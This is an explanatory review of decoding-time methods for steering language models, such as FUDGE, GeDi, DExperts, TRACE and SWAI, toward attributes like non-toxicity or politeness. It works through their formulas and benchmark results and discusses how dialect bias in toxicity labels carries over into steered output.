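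If the predicted probabilities of the attribute were exact, the program would write as the base model does in texts that have the attribute. A developer could get the same result by generating many texts with the base model and keeping only those with the attribute. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this can be very inefficient. In one of their tests, GPT-2 Medium had to complete rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter and failed on all 154 first lines.

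Most methods also raise the second factor to a power $\omega$, the control strength. With $\omega = 2$, the products in the example become 0.024 and 0.324, and the second token's probability rises to about 93%. A power above 1 departs from Bayes' rule because it overweights the evidence about the attribute. This gives firmer control but moves the text further from what the model would normally write.

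The hard part is finding $P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$, because an exact value would require summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has about $10^{94}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The three methods estimate the value in different ways.

### FUDGE

FUDGE uses a classifier trained on partial texts. If people have labelled "I would prefer tea" as formal, the training set also contains "I", "I would" and "I would prefer", all labelled "formal". Many of these beginnings also occur in informal sentences, so the classifier learns to give them a probability between 0 and 1 that the full sentence will be formal. At each generation step, FUDGE appends each of the base model's 200 most probable tokens to the text so far, and the classifier scores all 200 versions.

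Because the labels describe finished texts, the classifier can favour a token that makes the attribute more likely later, even if the token doesn't show the attribute itself. In the couplet test, one line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE generated the two-syllable word "pretty", which let it end the line with "clear" on the tenth. It completed 44% of the couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

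Yang and Klein trained the couplet classifiers on 10 million texts that GPT-2 Medium had written. A program could check metre and rhyme, so no one had to label the texts. The formality classifier did need labelled text, which came from the entertainment and music section of GYAFC, a dataset of formal and informal English. They used it to steer a model translating informal Spanish conversations. Steering raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.0 to 18.0. A second model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style reached 0.96 on formality, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because much of the meaning was lost.

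### GeDi

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to write text with or without an attribute, depending on a code word at the start. This gives two class-conditional models in one network. GeDi runs the network under both codes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the text. If both kinds of text are equally common,

$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P_a(x_{\le t})}{P_a(x_{\le t}) + P_{\bar a}(x_{\le t})}$$

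where $x_{\le t}$ is the text including the candidate token, $P_a$ is its probability under the code for the attribute, and $P_{\bar a}$ is its probability under the opposite code.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) work through the same calculation for positive sentiment, starting from the text "The painting". The word "good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so the chance that the text is positive if "good" comes next is 0.1/0.11, or 91%. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, which gives 37.5%.

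Two runs of the network produce this estimate for the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier has to run once for each candidate token. Comparing the two classes also cancels out whatever they share. A network trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a similarly high probability under both codes, so GeDi doesn't favour them and can steer other kinds of text without turning them into film reviews.

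For toxicity, Krause and colleagues used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The toxic label covered profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. For sentiment, they used film reviews from IMDb.

### DExperts

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two separate models, an expert on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert on text without it. At each step DExperts adds the difference between their logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, to the base model's logits:

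$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

The formula multiplies each token's ordinary probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the control strength, before rescaling. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $P^+/P^-$ is the factor by which a token changes the odds of the attribute. In the painting example, this ratio is 10 for "good" and 0.6 for "of".

GeDi and FUDGE weight each token by an attribute probability, which cannot exceed 1. DExperts uses the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, which has no upper limit and could give a very improbable token an enormous boost. DExperts therefore applies top-p to the base model's probabilities first, so the experts can only reweight the tokens that remain.

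DExperts took its toxicity data from a second Jigsaw competition. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Even with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. The sentiment models were trained on 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews.

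### The toxicity tests on GPT-2

Krause and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of toxic comments, choosing openings that were not clearly toxic themselves. People rated 100 continuations per method on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, and two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. Ratings of language quality did not fall.

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on GPT-2 Large. They took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how improbable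 the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

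PPLM, an older method, uses a classifier to adjust the hidden states at every step. It was so slow that the team tested it on only 1,000 prompts. DAPT trains GPT-2 itself further, here on the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web pages. The version of DExperts with only an anti-expert uses the base model in place of the expert, so it needs only toxic comments for training. It still beat GeDi on toxicity, but its text was much less fluent than the full method's.

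Human raters saw a smaller effect. On 120 prompts, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. But the raters compared single continuations, while the table records the worst of 25, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway.

DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a closed model, because OpenAI's API then returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. Using experts built on GPT-2, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

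These results are now historical. Base models like GPT-2 could not reliably follow an instruction to be polite, so the main alternative to steering them was to retrain them.

### Control strength and fluency

When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment with $\alpha = 3.2$, it continued neutral prompts positively 94.5% of the time, compared with about half the time without steering. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively without steering, the figure was only 36.4%. Raising $\alpha$ further would have helped a little, but perplexity had already risen from 29 to 46. In a trial of rewriting sentences, setting $\alpha$ to −4 turned "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" into a sentence about cats playing with "rotten cereal", which is more negative but no longer about the same thing.

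Zhong and colleagues found that fluency can drop suddenly once the control strength passes a critical value, and they call this drop attribute collapse. The painting example shows why it happens. Suppose the base model gives "of" a probability of 30% and "good" only 0.1%, because "The painting good" is ungrammatical. "Of" is then 300 times as likely as "good" before any steering. The attribute chance is 91% for "good" and 37.5% for "of", a ratio of 2.4, and each increase of 1 in the control strength multiplies the odds of "good" over "of" by that ratio. If the choice is only between these two words, the probability of "good" rises as follows.

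| Control strength | GeDi's attribute chances | Air-Decoding's attribute chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 7 | 62% | 4% |
| 10 | 96% | 12% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Air-Decoding, replaces every probability $P$ from the two class-conditional models with $-1/\ln P$ before comparing them. The chances become 67% for "good" and 46% for "of", which still favours "good", but only by a factor of 1.4. In their sentiment test with GPT-2 Medium, Air-Decoding produced the wanted sentiment 96.8% of the time with a perplexity of 26.7. GeDi reached 94.2% with a perplexity of 169.9, and DExperts 94.7% with 52.0. Air-Decoding's perplexity also stayed stable as they increased the strength. By the arithmetic above, though, "good" would still win at a higher strength.

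GeDi's default exponent was 30. This is less extreme than it looks because GeDi also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text, so a single token changes the estimate less as the text grows. Liu and colleagues saw a smooth trade-off with no sudden collapse for values of $\alpha$ up to 3.4. Top-p probably explains much of this, since it would normally remove "good" after "The painting" before the experts adjusted the probabilities.

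Perplexity can also fail to show that text has become repetitive. Yang and Klein tested a baseline that added a fixed number to the logits of all words on a topic list. The text stayed varied with a bias of 4, but with a bias of 8 the model repeated the listed words over and over, and the ratio of different words to text length fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5 because repeated words are easy to predict.

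A constant strength is a crude setting in any case, since some positions in a sentence leave more room for choice than others. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust it at every step according to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the candidates. They raise the language model's probabilities to the power

$$\alpha_{\text{LM}} = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e}$$

where $e$ is the entropy. The attribute chances get a power of the same form, computed from their own entropy and multiplied by a fixed overall strength. If the language model is almost certain of the next word, as it might be of "York" after "New", $e$ is close to 0 and the power is close to 2, so the attribute has little chance of overriding the model. If many words would fit and $e$ is 4, the power is only 1.2.

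This changes little at most positions. Shin and colleagues measured average entropies of about 3 for prepositions and 5 for adjectives, which correspond to powers of 1.25 and 1.17. Most of the effect probably comes from positions where one word is nearly certain.

They tested ECO decoding on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations labelled by emotion and purpose, such as asking a question. For a fair comparison, they set the overall strength of each method so that its grammar score matched that of the unsteered model. With DialoGPT, a model of 176 million parameters, ECO decoding raised FUDGE's success rate from 77.0% to 81.0% on emotion and from 41.1% to 46.4% on purpose. It added less than 1.5% to the running time.

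The gains on a larger model were much smaller. When Llama 2 7B was steered by a related method called Director, ECO decoding raised success on emotion from 75.4% to 75.7%, or three more of the 1,286 test replies. A plain instruction in the prompt reached 76.3% on the same model. The gain for Llama 2 was larger on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about bookings and travel, where success on emotion rose from 65.7% to 68.5%.

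### Extra models and shared vocabularies

Each of these methods runs at least one additional model alongside the base model. In Liu and colleagues' timings, GPT-2 Large alone took 0.094 seconds to write 20 tokens. DExperts took 0.186 seconds with small experts and 0.334 with large ones, GeDi took 0.276, and PPLM took more than 25 seconds. The small experts reduced toxicity as well as the large ones, but the text was slightly less fluent. The relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows. GeDi added 58% to the time per token on GPT-2 XL, which is about twice the size of GPT-2 Large.

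Memory can be a bigger obstacle than speed. GeDi and DExperts need a separate fine-tuned model for each new attribute, so a product that controls emotion, topic and politeness at once has to keep all of those models in memory. Shin and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments for this reason.

The steering model must also split text into the same tokens as the base model. DExperts adds the logits entry by entry, so entry 5,000 has to stand for the same token in all three models. If the base model has "goblin" as one token and the expert splits it into "gob" and "lin", the expert has no matching logit to add. A developer can replace the base model without retraining the steering model only if the new model keeps the old tokenizer. Developers often change tokenizers between generations, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, so the trained experts may be useless after an upgrade,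 though the labelled data are still usable.

### Judging a text by its beginning

Toxicity is a property of a whole text, but the program has to choose each token before the rest exists. Krause and colleagues found that this sometimes made one version of GeDi stop in the middle of a sentence. Only a finished text could get a very high non-toxicity score, since an unfinished one might still turn toxic, so ending early was the safest choice. They fixed this by adding a prior assumption, with odds of about 7 to 1, that the text was non-toxic, but then had to tighten another setting to keep toxic tokens out.

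FUDGE addresses the problem more directly by training its classifier on partial texts, but the classifier learns how the texts in its training data continued. If those texts are comments by people, it estimates the chance that a person's comment would turn toxic after a given opening. The base model may continue the same opening quite differently. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch in the couplet test by training on GPT-2's own output, which was possible only because a program could label it.

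Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, separate predicting how the text will continue from judging whether the result will have the attribute. To predict the continuation, they use a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model. At each step it is in one of 4,096 hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. They trained it on 10 million texts written by the base model so that it roughly imitates that model.

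For the second question, TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the attribute score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. Because the future depends only on the current state, the program can work backwards from the end of the text and compute $F_t(s)$, the expected product of all remaining weights from state $s$. The estimate for a candidate token is then

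$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) \approx \prod_{i \le t} w(x_i) \cdot \sum_{s} P(s \mid x_{\le t})\, F_t(s)$$

In a small example with two states, $F_t$ is 0.95 in the first and 0.40 in the second. "His" leads to the first state with probability 0.90 and "her" with probability 0.30, and all the words so far have a weight of 1. The estimate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895 for "his" and 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565 for "her". TRACE therefore makes "her" less likely because of what tends to follow it, even though the word itself has no penalty. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) use a similar look-ahead in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* to keep newer Llama and Qwen models to a prescribed output format.

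The sum is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model it imitates. The weights also ignore context, so "kill" counts the same in "kill time" as in a threat. A neural classifier fitted the toxicity scores far better, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.386.

On the prompts that Liu and colleagues had used, TRACE nevertheless cut the share with a toxic continuation from 25.4% to 2.6% for GPT-2 Large, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. For Gemma 2B, a newer Google model, the share fell from 23% to 2%. Generating text took about 10% longer than without control. Preparing the hidden Markov model takes about 20 hours on one GPU for each base model, but adding a new attribute then takes seconds. A stronger setting lowered the share for GPT-2 to 1.6% but made the text less fluent, raising perplexity to 29.8.

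Weng and colleagues list these figures next to the old ones for GeDi and DExperts, which they copied from earlier papers, but comparing the two sets is unreliable. Unmodified GPT-2 Large produced a toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts in 2021 but only 25.4% in the new test, so by this table DAPT, at 36.0%, would have made GPT-2 more toxic. A likely reason for the drop is that Perspective API had changed in the meantime. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the models in a well-known benchmark with a recent version of the service, the models' ranking changed.

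Comparing each method with its own starting point is somewhat fairer. TRACE removed 90% of the cases with a toxic continuation and DExperts removed 75%, so TRACE is probably better, but the margin is uncertain. The firmest comparison is with DPO, which retrains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, because Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves. It reached the same 2.6% on GPT-2 Large, but its output was much less varied.

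TRACE still needs labels. Perspective API scored both the texts used to learn the toxicity weights and the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect peculiarities of its scoring. When GPT-4o mini also scored the Gemma 2B outputs, the improvement was smaller, from 4.39 to 4.69 on a five-point scale. Weng and colleagues also had TRACE imitate 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using about 300 labelled question-and-answer pairs for each. It did better than a plain role instruction for most characters, but the classifier that scored the outputs had also steered them.

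## When the labelled data do not fit the job

The toxicity labels used by GeDi, DExperts and TRACE all ultimately come from people's ratings of online comments. Two 2021 studies found that detoxifying models with these labels also made them worse at handling harmless text written in African-American English or about minorities.

### What detoxified models lost

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: GeDi, PPLM, DAPT and a filter that generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic. The labels for all four came from Civil Comments, a Jigsaw collection of online comments.

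They measured the damage by calculating each detoxified model's perplexity on harmless, human-written tweets. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. One set of tweets was in African-American English, a second expressed the same content in what the team calls White-Aligned English, and a third contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the gap between the dialects grew with the control strength. Perplexity on the African-American English tweets was about three times that on their counterparts before steering, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting tested. That last figure is an extreme case, and Xu and colleagues set GeDi's strength to only 0.3 for their main comparison because the default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

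Some of the overall increase probably arose because the methods were trained on comments but applied to tweets. But crowdworkers also noticed a difference between the dialects. They read the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, and chose between a continuation by plain GPT-2 and one by a detoxified version. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified continuations compared worse with GPT-2's when the prompt was in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often in that dialect as in White-Aligned English.

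In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested three methods on a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. The methods were PPLM, a filter on the finished output, and a filter on the training data that removed every document above a set Perspective API toxicity score. The strictest training filter left 22% of the documents. The share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 44% to 17% with that filter, to 5% with the output filter, and to 1% with all three methods together. Human raters also found the detoxified text less toxic.

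The training filter raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on every group of texts the team examined. The loss rose more for sentences about actresses than for those about actors, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. It rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted them better than those about any other ethnic group.

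A small increase in loss does not prove that a method is harmless, however. Suppose a filter accepts every text it likes and accepts any other text with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Welbl and colleagues show that, for a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18. A filter that blocked almost every text about actresses could therefore raise the loss on those texts by at most 0.18, about as much as the strictest training filter raised it on the least toxic documents.

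Only GeDi changes the logits, but all of these methods rely on toxicity labels, which makes the labels the likeliest source of the damage.

### From the annotator to the next token

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, describes research by Sap and colleagues on how such labels arise. In 2019, they found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

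Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can learn to treat a word like "gay" as a sign of toxicity in itself. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the word is more common in toxic comments than in others.

Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets in Welbl and colleagues' sample above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the White-Aligned ones. The two groups of tweets did not match in content, so the difference alone does not prove that the classifier is biased. The team got better evidence by using tweets in both dialects as prompts and having Perspective API and people judge what the model wrote next.

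| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | White-Aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prompts with a toxic continuation (Perspective API) | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered, prompts with a toxic continuation (Perspective API) | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered, average human rating from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, average human rating from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective API's scores, the model wrote more toxic text after African-American English prompts, but the human ratings show no clear difference. Each human rating is based on only 100 texts, so a modest real difference could have gone undetected.

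Steering carries this bias into the choice of the next token. Suppose "goin" and "going" are equally probable, and a classifier gives the text a 0.6 chance of being harmless after "goin" and 0.9 after "going". Multiplying the probabilities by these chances and rescaling lowers "goin" from 50% to 40%. At a control strength of 5 it falls to 12%, and at 10 to 1.7%. The same happens at the next dialect word, so a moderate bias in the classifier can nearly remove a dialect from the output. This is why Xu and colleagues saw the gap widen as they increased the control strength.

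The bias also distorts the measurement of success. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's texts that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of such texts from the model trained with the strictest filter, presumably because the filter had removed more of the real abuse than of the false alarms. One of the researchers checked 50 of these continuations and found that about a third were harmless, a third were toxic and a third were unclear.

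Some texts that had nothing to do with minorities also received high toxicity scores in error. One list of seven high-scoring texts includes a beer review, a passage about truffle oil and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato" whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, which probably explains the scores. Reducing such scores further would make the model avoid harmless words like these without making it less toxic.

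### Label shift and domain shift

Even perfectly fair labels describe only the texts in a dataset, which may differ from the texts a model writes. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) describes two such mismatches.

Label shift means that an attribute is more or less common in use than in the training data. Less than 15% of the Jigsaw training comments carry the toxic label, but a model deployed in an especially hostile forum might produce toxic text far more often. If only the share changes, and toxic texts otherwise look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

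$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of toxic texts in the training data and $\pi'$ the share among the texts the classifier is used on. Suppose a classifier trained on data with 15% toxic texts gives a comment a 30% chance of being toxic. The correct probability is 71% if half the texts it is used on are toxic, and 2.4% if only 1% are.

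Label shift is fairly easy to correct once the developer knows how common each label is in the model's output, which they can estimate by labelling a sample. Label shift also matters less for DExperts, because the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities it uses doesn't depend on how common toxic text is.

Domain shift is harder to repair because the texts themselves differ. The same word can point to different labels, so each word may need a different correction, and no single factor can provide that. Ashok and Póczos give the example of sentiment classifiers that are trained on film reviews and then applied to continuations of news or chat. "Chilling" is praise in a review of a thriller but usually negative in a news report about a hospital. Toxicity classifiers have the same problem. Perspective API was trained on comments from online discussions, and Welbl and colleagues note that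 scoring a language model's output is outside the API's intended use.

A developer could avoid both mismatches by having people label the model's own output, but the work is expensive and unpleasant. Welbl and colleagues employed 49 annotators and collected at least three ratings per text. About 62% of the annotators reported that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic language. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.72 for the two coders in the entrapment exercise. The instructions left unclear whether a text was toxic if it quoted an insult to reject it, or if it was rude about Nazis.

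Each new attribute needs another dataset, and a finished dataset is hard to revise. If a company later decides that rudeness about Nazis is acceptable, people have to relabel the affected texts and retrain the classifier.

### Labels from a language model

Ashok and Póczos propose replacing the annotators with a language model. The developer needs a set of typical prompts and a written description of the attribute. The procedure has three steps.

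First, the developer runs the prompts through the model they want to control, without any steering. Ashok and Póczos used up to 10,000 prompts for most tasks and generated three continuations of each, or up to 30,000 texts. Next, a capable model labels each text according to whether it has the attribute. They used GPT-3.5 with a few labelled examples. Finally, the developer trains a smaller classifier, in this case RoBERTa-large, on the labelled texts, and this classifier can then steer the first model.

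This deals directly with domain shift, because the classifier learns from the kind of text it will judge. It also reduces label shift, because attributes are about as common in the training texts as in the model's ordinary output. A developer can try an unusual attribute, such as the style of a British rapper or prose that a five-year-old can understand, without collecting existing texts. To change the attribute's definition, the developer edits a sentence and reruns the labelling.

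If the model almost never writes like a British rapper without being asked, the dataset will contain very few positive examples. If 1% of 30,000 texts qualified, the classifier would have only 300 positive examples to learn from. A strongly steered model may also write texts unlike those the classifier was trained on.

The larger problem is that the method now depends on the labelling model and its prompt. Ashok and Póczos acknowledge that it works only if the model classifies the texts reasonably well. For toxicity, they asked GPT-3.5 "is the text toxic?" and gave one toxic and one harmless example. The prompt didn't define toxicity, so the labels depended on what GPT-3.5 had learned about it in training. For excitement, the example of an exciting text was a sentence about the police finding a woman called Carrie on her front lawn, which someone else might well have called dull.

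### Can a prompt define the attribute?

Some evidence suggests that a developer can revise the definition a model applies by editing the prompt. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three current models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts. They also reworded some definitions without changing their meaning, to see how many labels changed because of wording alone. For protest, switching definitions changed 39.5% to 47.1% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording changed only 5.6% to 12.0%. When one definition excluded strikes, all three models stopped counting a picket by nurses as a protest and cited the exclusion.

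For hate speech, a new definition changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, and rewording changed 1.4% to 2.2%. No model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so even these small changes can replace much of the positive class from which a classifier would learn.

A definition helps less when the label depends on who is speaking and to whom. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves with pride or affection. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was friendly or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The general-purpose models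 tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old. Still, the contrast with the protest results makes sense, because a text usually states whether people were on strike but often omits who wrote it.

Even with a fixed definition, the labels depend on how the developer sets up the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 set-ups that used the same definitions. Some set-ups presented tweets in groups of six, asked about offensive language and hate speech together, or requested a confidence score. Across models and set-ups, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The developer therefore no longer knows how common the attribute really is, which brings back a form of label shift.

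Repeating the same set-up would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between set-ups, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Human labels also vary with task design, though less than the models' labels did in this comparison. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on the labels, so it is unknown how much of the variation would carry over to a steered model.

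The wording of the annotation prompt adds to the uncertainty in the labels. In one test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Logit steering based on such labels can therefore be affected by the same sensitivity to wording that makes prompting unreliable.

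### Dialect bias in the new labels

Language models have also learned the dialect bias that distorted the human labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 messages, each written in both standard American English and African-American English. Eighteen of the models labelled the African-American English versions as toxic more often, and all 19 labelled them as angry more often. The average difference in toxicity labels across all 19 models was 9.1 percentage points.

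In a separate set of 15 short introductions, the models called the African-American English versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for this, though some people would defend it as a description of office conventions. Either way, a classifier trained on such labels to make a chatbot sound professional would largely detect dialect. The toxicity result is harder to defend because the messages said the same thing, but it rests on only 20 pairs, which Törnberg constructed.

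Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing the model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal this bias. The sample may contain hardly any African-American English, and the human labels may share the bias. Testing for bias with names could even be falsely reassuring. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, but rated writers of African-American English as much less employable. Labelling the same texts in two dialects, as Törnberg did, is a better test and needs no human labels.

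Developers who rely on prompts still depend on labelled data, because training a model to follow instructions usually involves a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African-American English than for those in mainstream white English. The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African-American English. When a developer prompts a model for a polite answer, the result may therefore reflect the same kind of bias, from labels the developer never sees.

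## Steering with word counts in the SWAI experiment

SWAI, which An and colleagues tested on base Llama models, needs labelled texts but trains no model on them. It counts how often each token occurs in texts with and without an attribute, then raises the logits of tokens that are typical of the attribute. With SWAI, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at the requested reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for an instruction in the prompt, 39.0% for GeDi and 35.1% for DExperts. Guessing among the three reading levels would score about 33%, so the other three methods barely beat chance.

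### Scoring a token

The simplest score would compare a token's frequency in the two groups of texts. This is unreliable for rare tokens. A name that happened to occur twice in polite texts and nowhere else would look like a perfect sign of politeness. SWAI uses a type of score that goes back to Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, who were studying the language of political conflict. It first computes how much higher the token's odds are in texts with the attribute, on a logarithmic scale:

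$$d = \ln\frac{c + a}{n + A - c - a} - \ln\frac{c' + a}{n' + A - c' - a}$$

Here $c$ is the token's count in texts with the attribute and $n$ is the total number of tokens in those texts, while $c'$ and $n'$ are the same figures for all other texts. The small number $a$ keeps the formula defined when a count is zero. It is larger for tokens that are common in the whole corpus, and $A$ is its sum over all tokens. The final score divides $d$ by its approximate standard error:

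$$s = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c + a} + \dfrac{1}{c' + a}}}$$

Suppose "kindly" occurs 50 times in 10,000 tokens of polite requests and 20 times in 20,000 tokens of other requests. If the smoothing adds 1% of the combined counts, $a$ is 0.7 and $A$ is 300. Then $d$ is 1.58, so the odds of "kindly" are almost five times as high in polite requests. The standard error is 0.26, which gives a score of 6.1. If the counts were only 5 and 2, $d$ would still be 1.57, but the standard error would rise to 0.82 and the score would fall to 1.9. topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to software that computes this kind of score, treats values above 1.96 as roughly significant, and 1.9 is just below that threshold.

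These are the highest-scoring tokens for five of the labels that An and colleagues used.

| Label | Top tokens | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | people, full stop, very, they, million | 13.7 |
| Intermediate | However, m, bn, mainly, charge | 3.0 |
| Advanced | being, as, by, out, comma | 6.9 |
| Polite | Thanks, help, for, please, you | 11.9 |
| Impolite | why, Why, 't, not, And | 10.1 |

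Token counts capture a little grammar as well as vocabulary. Elementary texts have more full stops and advanced texts have more commas, presumably because advanced texts use longer sentences. The counts also reflect accidents of the corpus. The elementary articles apparently spell out "million" and "billion" where the intermediate ones write "m" and "bn". "Map" scores as polite and "player" as impolite, though neither word is related to politeness.

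The intermediate level has almost no vocabulary of its own, with only about six tokens reaching 1.96. For toxicity, "black" and "woman" both score above 15, well into the range of the swear words. With only two labels, a token that is typical of one is equally untypical of the other, so steering away from toxic text would also steer away from "black" and "woman". This association is already in the word counts, so the problem that Xu, Welbl and their colleagues found in 2021 appears even without training a classifier.

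### From scores to the next token

At each step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by their scores for the target label, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. This multiplies the odds of each favoured token against any unfavoured one by about 4.5. The table shows the effect on four invented candidates for the token after "Logging is", with "bad" and "not" favoured.

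| Candidate | No bias | Bias of 1 | Bias of 1.5 | Bias of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | 40% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| detrimental | 35% | 24.5% | 18.7% | 9.2% |
| bad | 15% | 28.5% | 35.9% | 48.1% |
| not | 10% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 32.1% |

A token's score is the same in every sentence. Context affects only which tokens are candidates, since a word that makes no sense at that point is unlikely to be among the model's top 100. This is why the method does less damage than a fixed bias on a word list, which can force a word in anywhere.

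SWAI gives the bonus to half of the candidates at every step, even when none of them has much to do with the attribute. If "York" has a probability of 99% after "New" but is in the half that doesn't get the bonus, its probability can fall to about 96%. Unlike SWAI, ECO decoding would steer less at such a position.

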